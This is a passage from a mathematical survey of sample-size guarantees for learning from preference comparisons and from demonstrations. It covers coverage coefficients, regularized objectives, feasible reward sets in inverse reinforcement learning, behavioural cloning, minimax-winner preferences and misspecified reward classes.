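comparisons, leaving out factors of the dimension and other logarithms. Offline learning needs $C_{\mathrm{loc}}/\varepsilon^2$. The online method still has a $1/\varepsilon^2$ term, but coverage no longer multiplies it. For $R=5$, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon^2=0.001$, the formulas give about 76,000 comparisons online and ten million offline.

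A second method in the same paper removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. Developers can collect half of each batch before training starts, because it comes from a fixed distribution chosen to make the comparisons as informative as possible. The other half comes from the current policy, so a fixed dataset is not enough for this guarantee either.

### From regularized loss to true reward

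A fast rate for the regularized objective does not imply a fast rate for true reward. For any comparator $\pi$, the definitions give

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

More data shrinks only the first term. Suppose the occasional response from the earlier example, with reference probability 0.099, has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. With $\beta=1$, the target policy gives the good response only 23% of the time. A learner with unlimited data has no regularized loss, but its expected true reward is still 0.77 below the maximum.

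This inequality guarantees a true loss of $\varepsilon$ only if $\beta$ is at most about $\varepsilon/D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Substituting this value into the pessimistic bound turns $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ back into $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the comparator's KL divergence.

With the chi-squared penalty, the required sample size also depends on the coverage coefficient again. The comparator's penalty is $\beta(C^\pi-1)/2$, and with the best $\beta$ the required sample size is again of order $C^\pi/\varepsilon^2$, as for chiPO.

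The table below therefore applies only to the regularized loss. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the entries omit constants and most logarithms. In each row, $C_\star$ and $D_\star^2$ refer to the optimal policy under that row's penalty. $D_{\max}^2$ is the largest value of $D^2(s,a)$.

| Setting | Coverage assumption | Data sufficient for a loss of $\varepsilon$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
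| KL, reward class, greedy | Every response: $D_{\max}^2$ | $D_{\max}^2\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
| KL, comparisons, greedy | None, but an exponential factor | $e^{1/\beta}\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | See the last row |
| KL, reward class, pessimistic | Target only: $D_\star^2$ | $D_\star^2\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $C_\star\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
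| KL, unrelated rewards, pessimistic, $\varepsilon<\beta$ | Target only: $C_\star$ | $SAC_\star/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | The same |
| KL, unrelated rewards, pessimistic, $\varepsilon>\beta$ | Target only: $C_\star$ | $SAC_\star/\varepsilon^2$ | The same |
| Forward KL, unrelated rewards, pessimistic | Target only: $C_\star$ | $SAC_\star^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
| Forward KL, reward class, pessimistic | Target only: $C_\star$ and $D_\star^2$ | $C_\star D_\star^2\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$, from unrelated rewards |
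| $\alpha$-strongly convex $f$, greedy | None | $\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon)$ | The same |
| KL, comparisons, any offline method | Target only: $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ | Depends on the method | $C_{\mathrm{loc}}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |

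## Guarantees for rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recordings of an expert at work. Unlike a comparison, which includes the option the labeller rejected, a demonstration contains only what the expert did, so the data cover the expert's path well but often contain nothing about the alternatives. The expert's policy is usually the comparator, and its density ratio is 1 when the expert generated the data, but inferring the reward is still difficult because many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

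### The feasible reward set

Suppose the expert acts optimally. A reward function is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and the feasible reward set contains all such functions. The set is never empty, since every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, a different group from the one behind KL-PCB, describe the set with a formula that goes back to Ng and Russell (2000). Take any function $V_h(s)$, with $V_{H+1}=0$, and any function $A_h(s,a)\ge0$. Then set

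$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s,a\big]-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the expert never takes }a\text{ in }s\text{ at step }h\}.$$

Working backwards from the last step shows that $V$ is the optimal value function under this reward and that $A$ is how much value a non-expert action loses. Every feasible reward has this form. Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward mapping" for the function that turns a pair $(V,A)$ into a reward.

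The terms with $V$ cancel along a trajectory, which leaves

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[V_1(s_1)]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H A_h(s_h,a_h)\,\mathbf 1\{a_h\text{ is not an expert action}\}\Big].$$

So $V$ raises the value of every policy by the same amount, and only $A$ affects how policies rank. Demonstrations show which actions have zero $A$, but not how large $A$ is for other actions. If a driver always crosses a river by the bridge, we can infer that the bridge is at least as good as taking the ferry or driving into the water, but not that the ferry is better than the water. A few comparisons between the ferry and the water would show which is better.

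For example, suppose a worker spends the first year either training or in a paid job. Training always makes the worker skilled in the second year, and the job does so half the time. The true reward is 0 for training, 0.3 for the job, 1 for a skilled second year and 0 for an unskilled one. The expected total reward is 1 for training and 0.8 for the job, so the expert trains. In the formula, this reward has $V_1=1$, $V_2=1$ if skilled and 0 if unskilled, and $A=0.2$ for the job. Setting $V=0$ and keeping $A=0.2$ gives another feasible reward.

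| Reward | Training | Job | Skilled year | Unskilled year | Total for training | Total for job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Same $A$, $V=0$ | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Training is better by 0.2 under both rewards. The two rewards agree on every policy in this environment, although only the first reflects what the worker cares about.

### Experts who make mistakes

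An expert's mistakes carry information about the size of reward gaps, just as noisy labels do in the Bradley-Terry model. In the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the expert chooses a whole trajectory with probability

$$\mathbb{P}(\tau)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'\in\mathcal T(s)}e^{r(\tau')}},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward and $\mathcal T(s)$ contains every possible trajectory from the starting state $s$. The dynamics have to be deterministic. Otherwise, chance would help to choose the trajectory, and the model would treat luck as a preference.

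Zhu and colleagues analyse the maximum likelihood estimate in this model for linear rewards. Let $N_{\mathcal T}$ be the largest number of trajectories from any starting state. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{N_{\mathcal T}^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Pessimistic MLE with this radius has its usual guarantee. The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ differs from the one for comparisons because it averages over all pairs of possible trajectories, including those the expert never chose.

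With 4 actions and 10 steps, there can be $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ trajectories. The sample size in the guarantee grows with the square of this number, about $1.1\times10^{12}$. Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could improve this factor.

For large samples, a direct calculation removes the factor. Let $W$ be the gap between the highest and lowest total reward. The expert then chooses each trajectory with probability at least $e^{-W}/N_{\mathcal T}$. The information in one demonstration about a direction $u$ is the variance of $\langle u,\phi(\tau)\rangle$ under the expert's choices, where $\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of the trajectory's features. This variance is at least $e^{-W}$ times the variance under uniform random choice, which is $\tfrac12 u^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}u$. If $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is invertible, the expected squared error in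 the data-weighted norm is therefore at most about $2e^Wd/n$, however many trajectories there are.

Suppose one of the four actions has reward 1 at each of the ten steps and the others have reward 0. The expert's choices are then independent across steps, and the expert picks the right action with probability $e/(e+3)\approx0.475$ and each wrong action with probability about 0.175. With 100 demonstrations, the right action is the most frequent at all ten steps with probability about 99.9%. A learner that maximizes the inferred reward then gets a total reward of 10, while the expert averages 4.75.

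Coverage is easy in this model because it makes the strong assumption that the expert chose each demonstration over every possible alternative. If the expert considered only a few trajectories, the estimate would treat the ones the expert never considered as if the expert had rejected them.

Zhu and colleagues also analyse experts who choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q^\star(s,a)}$. The number of actions then replaces the number of trajectories in the bound, so the factor falls from $10^{12}$ to 16. They leave pessimism for this model as an open problem because, as with comparisons of single actions, the data give no lower bound on the value of each candidate policy.

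### Learning a pessimistic reward mapping

Zhao and colleagues again assume an optimal expert and study how much data is needed to recover the whole reward mapping. Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), uses $K$ trajectories from a behaviour policy. At each recorded state, it also needs either an action from the expert or a label indicating whether the expert would take the recorded action. If the expert generated the trajectories, no extra labels are needed.

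The mapping has two unknown parts, the transition probabilities and the set of expert actions in each state. RLP estimates both by counting and then subtracts a penalty:

$$\hat r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s,a\big]-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{a\text{ not seen as an expert action}\}-b_h(s,a).$$

The penalty comes from Bernstein's inequality, which gives tighter bounds when the variance is small. Up to constants and a small term that depends on the target accuracy,

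$$b_h(s,a)\approx\sqrt{\frac{L\;\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big[V_{h+1}\mid s,a\big]}{N_h(s,a)}}+\frac{HL}{N_h(s,a)},$$

with a cap of order $H$. Here $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The factor $L$ makes the penalty large enough for all the pairs $(V,A)$ at once.

With high probability, $\hat r$ is then at most $r$ for every state, action and step, a property that Zhao and colleagues call monotonicity. The penalty compensates for errors in the transition probabilities. If an expert action is missing from the data, monotonicity still holds, because RLP subtracts an amount that it should have left out, which only lowers the estimate.

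Monotonicity makes later planning safe. Suppose that the expert's values under $r$ and $\hat r$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and that a planner finds a policy $\hat\pi$ whose value under $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon'$ of the best. Writing $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy,

$$J_r(\pi^E)-J_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J_r(\pi^E)-J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J_r(\pi^E)-J_{\hat r}(\pi^E)+\varepsilon'\;\le\;\varepsilon+\varepsilon'.$$

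The first step uses monotonicity, and the second uses the near-optimality of $\hat\pi$. Accuracy matters only along the comparator's path, as with lower confidence bounds in a bandit. Zhao and colleagues also allow a comparator that is $\bar\varepsilon$ short of optimal, and add $2\bar\varepsilon$ to the bound. By the same three steps, adding $\bar\varepsilon$ once is enough.

Without the penalty, a planner can choose the wrong action in the worker example. Suppose the learner uses the true $V$ and $A$, and the data contain the paid job only once. Half the time, that worker ends up unskilled, and the estimated reward of the job is $1-0-0.2=0.8$, although the true reward is 0.3. A planner in the real environment would then value the job at $0.8+0.5=1.3$ and training at 1, so it would choose the job and lose 0.2. Any penalty above 0.3 on the job prevents this mistake.

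The guarantee for RLP measures accuracy under an evaluation policy, which can be the expert's. The data must cover that policy in the sense that

$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\mathrm{eval}}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mathrm{b}}(s,a)}\le C^\star,$$

where $S$ is the number of states, and $d_h^{\mathrm{eval}}$ and $d_h^{\mathrm b}$ are the probabilities with which the evaluation and behaviour policies reach a state and action at step $h$. This is weaker than a limit on the largest ratio. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of

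$$\frac{H^4SC^\star\log\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^2SC^\star}{\Delta\,\varepsilon}$$

trajectories, leaving out logarithms. The quantity $\log\mathcal N$ measures the size of the set of pairs $(V,A)$ and is at most of order $S$. The second term applies when the expert supplies actions. In it, $\Delta$ is the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action that it ever takes. If labels state directly which actions are expert actions, the factor $1/\Delta$ disappears.

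When the evaluation policy is the expert's and the rewards lie between −1 and 1, $H^4$ improves to $H^3$ and $\Delta$ is no longer needed. For expert-generated data, Zhao and colleagues set $C^\star=1$ and get $H^3S\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$. This value of $C^\star$ is correct for an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. If the expert mixes over all $A$ actions in every state, each ratio is 1 but the sum has up to $HSA$ terms, so the definition gives $C^\star=A$.

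They also prove that any learner that recovers the mapping for all pairs $(V,A)$ needs at least on the order of $H^2SC^\star\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories in the worst case. The upper bound for the same task is $H^4S^2C^\star/\varepsilon^2$. The bounds match up to a factor of $H^2$ and logarithmic factors if there are at least as many actions as states. Most problems have more states than actions, which adds a factor of $S/A$ to the gap.

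The planning result assumes that the planner can find a good policy for $\hat r$ in the true environment, which requires a simulator or further interaction. A learner with only the dataset would also have to allow for errors in the dynamics while planning. In addition, the result compares $\hat r$ and $r$ for the same pair $(V,A)$, but the demonstrations don't show which pair describes the expert's actual reward. With $V=0$ and $A=0$, the true mapping gives a reward of zero, so any policy is optimal for it, however bad that policy is under the expert's actual reward.

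### When the data miss part of the state space

The definition of feasibility used so far requires the expert to be optimal from every state, including states it never reaches. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, argue that this is the wrong target for a fixed dataset, which may contain no expert actions in those states. They instead call a reward feasible if the expert's policy has the highest expected total reward from the usual starting states. Every reward that was feasible under the old definition remains feasible, and the expert's behaviour in states it never reaches no longer affects whether a reward is feasible.

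A learner cannot recover even this set if the data leave out some actions, because feasibility depends on where those actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues bound it between two sets. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards feasible under every transition model that agrees with the data on the state-action pairs the behaviour policy visits, and the super-feasible set contains those feasible under at least one such model. They prove that these are the tightest inner and outer approximations a learner can recover, even with unlimited data.

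In the worker example, suppose the data come only from experts, who all choose training. These data don't rule out that the job always makes the worker skilled. If it did, the job would be worth 1.3 under the true reward, and training would be a mistake. The true reward is therefore in the super-feasible set but not in the sub-feasible one.

This happens whenever a good long-term choice gives less immediate reward than an alternative. Lazzati and colleagues prove that with data from a deterministic expert alone, every reward function in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because another action might lead to exactly the same future, in which case only the immediate rewards matter. They conclude that IRL from expert data alone is similar to behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly,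 and shares its limitations.

Data from other policies can solve this problem. If the data include workers who took the job, and half of them became skilled, the true reward is certainly feasible once the data rule out a probability of becoming skilled above 0.7. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes 38 such workers at 95% confidence. In general, if a non-expert action leads to a different distribution of next states than the expert's action, and the learner knows that distribution, some reward in the sub-feasible set gives the non-expert action a higher immediate reward than the expert's.

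The first algorithm, IRLO, computes both sets from estimated transition probabilities. With finite data, the estimated inner set may contain infeasible rewards and the outer set may exclude feasible ones. The second, PIRLO, builds a confidence set of transition models and keeps a reward in the inner set only if the expert is optimal under all of them. It removes a reward from the outer set only if the expert is optimal under none of them. In practice, PIRLO uses a slightly more conservative test to keep the computation manageable. With high probability, the true feasible set then contains the estimated inner set and is contained in the estimated outer set.

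RLP applies pessimism by lowering each reward so that planning is safe, whereas PIRLO applies it by shrinking or enlarging sets of rewards so that claims about feasibility are safe. Lazzati and colleagues object that RLP's rewards make the expert only approximately optimal, and only when the behaviour policy is close enough to the expert's. They point out that a learner that sees the expert's actions can always make the expert exactly optimal by assigning a reward of 0 to those actions and −1 to all others.

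PIRLO can also check whether a reward from another source is feasible, and it reports when the data are insufficient to decide. The check takes polynomial time, of order $HS^2A\log S$. Lazzati and colleagues tried it with a human-interpretable reward on highway driving data.

The guarantees assume that the behaviour policy sometimes takes the expert's actions in the states the expert visits. The number of expert demonstrations needed is about $\log(1/\delta)/\rho_{\min}$ regardless of the target accuracy, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest state the expert reaches. For $\rho_{\min}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 300 demonstrations. The learner has to see every state on the expert's path at least once, so a state that the expert reaches once in a million trajectories would require millions of demonstrations, even though the state hardly affects the expert's average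 reward.

For IRLO, the bound on the size of the behaviour dataset grows like $H^3Z(\log(1/\delta)+S_{\max})\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $Z$ counts the combinations of state, action and step that the behaviour policy reaches, $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of states it reaches at any one step, and $\varepsilon$ is a normalized distance between the true and estimated sets. For PIRLO, the bound has a further term in which $H^6/\rho$ replaces $H^3Z$, where $\rho$ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any state and action on the expert's path. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, $H^3Z$ is at most 400,000, while $H^6/\rho$ is a billion if $\rho=0.001$. Lazzati and colleagues prove no lower bound, so it is unknown whether the extra term is necessary.

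### Copying the expert directly

If the goal is only to do as well as the expert in the same environment, behavioural cloning has a much simpler guarantee. Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. At each step, the learner repeats the expert's action in any state that appears in the $n$ demonstrations at that step, and acts arbitrarily in all other states. It therefore behaves exactly like the expert until it reaches a state missing from the demonstrations at that step, and it can lose at most $H$ after that.

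If the expert reaches a state with probability $x$ at some step, the chance that the demonstrations miss the state and a new trajectory reaches it is

$$x(1-x)^n\le xe^{-nx}\le\frac{1}{en}.$$

Adding this up over $S$ states and $H$ steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\le\frac{SH^2}{en}.$$

Rajaraman and colleagues proved a bound of this order in 2020. It holds for every reward function in this range, and the learner doesn't need to know the dynamics. Rare states add little to the loss because the expert seldom reaches them. The required number of demonstrations grows like $1/\varepsilon$, while the bound for RLP grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 states, ten steps and a loss of 0.1 out of a possible 10, cloning needs at most about 37,000 demonstrations. The corresponding expression for RLP with expert data is ten million times $\log\mathcal N$, omitting constants and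 other logarithmic factors. RLP solves a harder problem, since it recovers rewards for every pair $(V,A)$, most of which aren't needed to match the expert.

A similar argument works with very many states. Suppose the learner searches a finite class $\Pi$ of deterministic policies that contains the expert's, and picks one that agrees with all the demonstrations. A policy that departs from the expert on a fraction $p$ of trajectories survives $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every surviving policy therefore satisfies

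$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\le R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward. The number of steps doesn't appear separately. With a million policies, $R=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 1,700 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. Foster and colleagues studied this kind of guarantee for general policy classes in 2024.

Cloning is also what pessimism recommends when the learner knows only that the expert is optimal. Take the worst-case objective from FREEHAND, with the feasible rewards as the plausible ones and the expert as the reference:

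$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\text{ feasible}}\big\{J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi^E)\big\}.$$

The difference in brackets is never positive, since the expert is optimal under every feasible reward. Cloning the expert makes it zero. If a policy ever takes a non-expert action, some feasible reward makes that action worse than the expert's, so the policy's worst case is negative. Inferring a reward therefore can't improve on cloning in the worst case unless the learner has further information or assumptions.

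### When a learned reward helps

One such assumption is that the expert makes mistakes of a known kind. In the ten-step example with softmax choices, cloning reproduces the expert's mistakes and averages 4.75, while the learner that infers the reward gets 10. The improvement depends on the choice model. If the expert varied its actions for good reasons that the features don't capture, the learner would treat those choices as mistakes and change them.

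A restricted reward class can also help, because choices in one state then provide information about the reward in others. Suppose a driver wants to minimize travel time plus $c$ times the toll, with $c$ unknown. The driver pays a toll of 2 to save 10 minutes, so $c\le5$, and refuses a toll of 6 that would save 12 minutes, so $c\ge2$. At a new junction, a toll of 3 would save 20 minutes. The toll is equivalent to at most 15 minutes of travel, so paying it is optimal under every feasible reward, although no demonstration contains this junction. A cloning method with no such structure has no basis for choosing there. But if the toll is 4 and the saving is 12 minutes, the toll is equivalent to between 8 and 20 minutes, so the demonstrations don't determine whether paying is optimal.

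Transition data from other policies can help a learner recover from situations the expert rarely meets. Suppose a car drives for 100 steps and earns 1 for each step in its lane. At each step in the lane, there is a 0.1% chance that a gust pushes it onto the shoulder. The expert steers back after one step. With five demonstrations, there is about a 61% chance that none of them includes a gust. In that case, a clone has no example of what to do on the shoulder and may stay there, which would make it earn about 4.7 less per drive than the expert. If the learner also has data from worse drivers, it can learn which action leads back to the lane. A cautious reward, which is low in states where the expert was never seen, then gives it a reason to take that action.

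Several methods combine demonstrations with further offline data or a learned model of the dynamics. Chang and colleagues (2021) use data from other policies to reduce errors in imitation without requiring full coverage from those data. Yue and colleagues (2023) add conservatism to the reward in their CLARE algorithm, and Zeng and colleagues (2023) combine maximum likelihood with a learned world model.

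IRL researchers often hope that a reward will carry over to a changed environment, where copying the old actions could be a mistake. In the worker example, suppose that neither the training course nor the job teaches skills any more, so everyone ends up unskilled. The two feasible rewards now make different actions optimal.

| Reward | Total for training | Total for job | Recommended choice |
|---|---|---|---|
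| True reward | 0 | 0.3 | Job |
| Same $A$, $V=0$ | 0 | −0.2 | Training |

A policy optimized on the true reward makes the right change, but one optimized on the other reward repeats the expert's old choice. More demonstrations from the old environment can't separate the two rewards, because both rank all policies there the same way. Zhao and colleagues prove that RLP's rewards transfer to a new environment that is similar enough to the old one. Their result controls the estimation error for each pair $(V,A)$, so it doesn't determine which of these two rewards is correct. To determine that, the learner needs something else, such as demonstrations under different dynamics, a restriction on the reward class, or a direct comparison between a skilled and an unskilled year.

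## When the assumptions fail or the confidence set cannot be computed

Most of the guarantees so far assume that one reward function explains the labels, that the learner's class contains it, and that nobody has altered the labels. Pessimistic algorithms also need a confidence set that a computer can search. Each assumption can fail on its own, and the remaining guarantees depend on which one fails.

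### Preferences without a reward function

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if people usually prefer response A to B and B to C, they must also usually prefer A to C. Real preferences can break this rule, especially when the labels come from different groups. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. No reward function produces these probabilities. If labellers make the three comparisons equally often, maximum likelihood assigns the same reward to all three responses.

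Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite evidence of such cycles in human choices and note that fitted Bradley-Terry models predict only about 70% of labels. That accuracy is weak evidence against the model, because even the true reward would predict only 70% of labels if the two responses' rewards differed by 0.85. The researchers also trained networks that read both responses together and output a preference probability. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a test for reward models, these networks scored 80.7% with one base model and 94.8% with another, compared with 74.2% and 87.8% for Bradley-Terry models. In the other three categories, the two kinds of model were within two points of each other. Reading both responses together may help even when preferences contain no cycles, so the gain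 doesn't establish that cycles are common.

Without a reward, the learner needs another definition of the best policy. Let $\mathcal P^\star(s,a,b)$ be the probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$, and let $\ell^\star=2\mathcal P^\star-1$ be the margin, which lies between −1 and 1. Write $\ell^\star(\pi,\pi')$ for the average margin when one response comes from $\pi$ and the other from $\pi'$. The usual goal is the minimax winner,

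$$\pi_{\mathrm{MW}}\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\ell^\star(\pi,\pi').$$

This is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a response and the preferred one wins. The minimax winner doesn't lose on average to any opponent. In the cycle above, it gives each response a third of the time. The duality gap measures how far a learned policy is from this goal:

$$\mathrm{DG}(\hat\pi)=\max_\pi\ell^\star(\pi,\hat\pi)-\min_\pi\ell^\star(\hat\pi,\pi)=2\max_\pi\ell^\star(\pi,\hat\pi).$$

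A policy that always gives A loses to C by a margin of 0.4, so its gap is 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that always gives the response with the highest reward is a minimax winner.

### Why covering the winner is not enough

Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage cannot guarantee a small duality gap. A simple version of their construction has two possible worlds. In both, the reference policy gives responses $a$ and $b$ half the time each and never gives $c$ or $d$, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ each beat one another half the time. The worlds differ only in how $d$ performs.

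| Comparison | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ against $d$ | tie | $d$ always wins |
| $b$ against $d$ | $d$ always wins | tie |
| $c$ against $d$ | $c$ always wins | $d$ always wins |

Always giving $a$ is a minimax winner in World 1, and always giving $b$ is one in World 2. Each policy has a density ratio of only 2. But every label in the data is a coin flip in both worlds, so no amount of data can distinguish the two worlds.

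Huang and colleagues show that every learner has an expected gap of at least 1/8 in one of the worlds. The best possible bound is 1/2. If $\pi_a,\dots,\pi_d$ are the probabilities of the four responses, the gap is $2\max\{\pi_d,\,\pi_b-\pi_c\}$ in World 1 and $2(\pi_a+\pi_c)$ in World 2. If both gaps were below 1/2, then $\pi_a+\pi_c$ and $\pi_d$ would each be below 1/4 and $\pi_b$ would be below 1/2, so the probabilities would sum to less than 1. A policy that gives $b$ with probability 1/2 and $c$ and $d$ with probability 1/4 each has a gap of exactly 1/2 in both worlds. This argument also covers policies with $\pi_a+\pi_c$ between 1/4 and 1/2, which the two cases in the printed proof omit.

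When a reward exists, a policy's value depends only on its own responses, but in the game it also depends on the opponent's, and the opponent can choose responses that do not appear in the data.

### Which opponents the data must cover

Cui and Du met the same problem in 2022 in two-player games and proposed unilateral coverage, in which the data must cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent. For preferences, Huang and colleagues write the coefficient as

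$$C_{\mathrm{uni}}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,s,a,b}\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{MW}}(b\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid s)}.$$

This condition is demanding. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, suppose the winner always gives the occasional response. Its own density ratio is 10.1, but an opponent may give the rare response, which has a ratio of 1,000, so $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ is about 10,100.

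Huang and colleagues obtain a weaker condition with an iterative version of chiPO. The algorithm fits a preference function by least squares and then trains by self-play. In each round, the reward of a response is its estimated margin against the current policy, and the mixed chi-squared penalty keeps the next policy near the reference policy. The output is an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. Let $\Pi_C$ contain the policies whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is at most $C$ at every prompt. With $n$ labelled pairs and enough unlabelled ones, the gap is at most of order

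$$\min_{C\ge1}\left\{\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ell^\star(\pi,\hat\pi)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi_C}\ell^\star(\pi,\hat\pi)\Big]+C\,\frac{\log(|\Pi||\mathcal L|/\delta)}{\sqrt n}\right\},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the class of preference functions. The bracket is the extra margin that badly covered opponents can gain over well-covered ones. It is small if some well-covered policy is nearly the best reply to $\hat\pi$. In the four-response construction, only $d$ exploits the wrong choice and $d$ is never covered, so the bracket need not shrink. If all opponents are covered at level $C$, this bound requires on the order of $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for a gap of $\varepsilon$, although the accompanying text gives $C/\varepsilon^2$.

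Ye and colleagues add KL penalties for both players and apply pessimism directly. Their algorithm keeps every preference function close to the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat P$ on the data. It then chooses the policy that does best against the worst combination of an opponent and a plausible preference function. For a finite class $\mathcal P$, the shortfall from the equilibrium value is at most

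$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C_{\mathrm{game}}\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C_{\mathrm{game}}=\max_{\pi'}\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\frac{\big(\mathbb E_s[P(s,\pi_\star,\pi')-\hat P(s,\pi_\star,\pi')]\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{\mathrm{data}}\big[(P-\hat P)^2\big]}.$$

Here $\pi_\star$ is the equilibrium policy of the penalized game. The maximum over $\pi'$ makes this another form of unilateral coverage, but one that accounts for the structure of the class. With a million functions, $\delta=0.05$ and $C_{\mathrm{game}}=10$, about 540,000 comparisons guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 in penalized win probability. The bound has no factor exponential in the reward range because the learner never converts probabilities into rewards.

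### When the true reward is outside the class

Suppose a true reward exists but the learner's class doesn't contain it. With more data, the MLE approaches the function in the class whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, averaged over the recorded pairs. The remaining difference, the approximation error, depends on which pairs labellers compared, and collecting more of the same pairs doesn't change it.

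The effect on the guarantees follows from the argument for density ratios. Let $\varepsilon$ again be the centred root-mean-square error of the estimated reward under the reference policy. It is at most $\varepsilon_n+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, where $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks with the sample size and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ does not. Suppose that the learner maximizes the estimated value minus $e\sqrt{C^\pi-1}$. Then for any comparator $\pi$,

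$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le(\varepsilon+e)\sqrt{C^\pi-1}+(\varepsilon-e)\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}-1}.$$

If $e\ge\varepsilon$, the second term is at most zero and single-policy coverage is enough. A learner who trusts the class will instead set $e$ near $\varepsilon_n$. As the data grow, $e$ goes to zero while $\varepsilon$ stays near $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, so the bound again depends on the learned policy's own coverage and the guarantee becomes the one for a greedy policy. With $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}=0.05$ and a comparator that always gives the occasional response, a penalty with $e=0.05$ limits the loss to 0.30 at every sample size. With $e=0$, a policy that may choose the rare response has a bound of 1.73, which is useless because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

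Feature-based coverage is more fragile, because it can be small for responses that the data don't contain. Suppose again that features record whether an answer has a worked example and whether it has a source. A plain answer has a reward of 0, an answer with only an example has a reward of 1, and an answer with only a source has a reward of 0.3. An answer with both is too long and has a reward of 0.5. Labellers compare each pair of the first three answers equally often. The linear model fits these comparisons perfectly but predicts a reward of 1.3 for the answer with both.

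With the example answer as the reference point, the combined answer has a coverage norm of $\sqrt2$. If the estimates are accurate on the data and the confidence radius is $\beta$, the combined answer scores $0.3-\sqrt2\,\beta$ and the example answer scores 0. The pessimistic policy therefore picks the example answer, which is best, as long as $\beta$ is above 0.21. If the radius is $5/\sqrt n$, the policy switches to the combined answer after about 560 comparisons and loses 0.5 at every larger sample size. A density-ratio penalty would prevent this mistake because it would be infinite for the combined answer.

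Likelihood-based confidence sets also become too narrow. Suppose one function in the class predicts the recorded labels slightly worse than the MLE, by 0.001 in log-likelihood per comparison, but is much more accurate on rare responses. With a million functions in the class, FREEHAND's slack is 16.8, so the set will typically exclude that function after about 17,000 comparisons. A learner who knows a bound on the approximation error can let the slack grow in proportion to $n$, but then the set never shrinks to a point.

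### Private and corrupted labels

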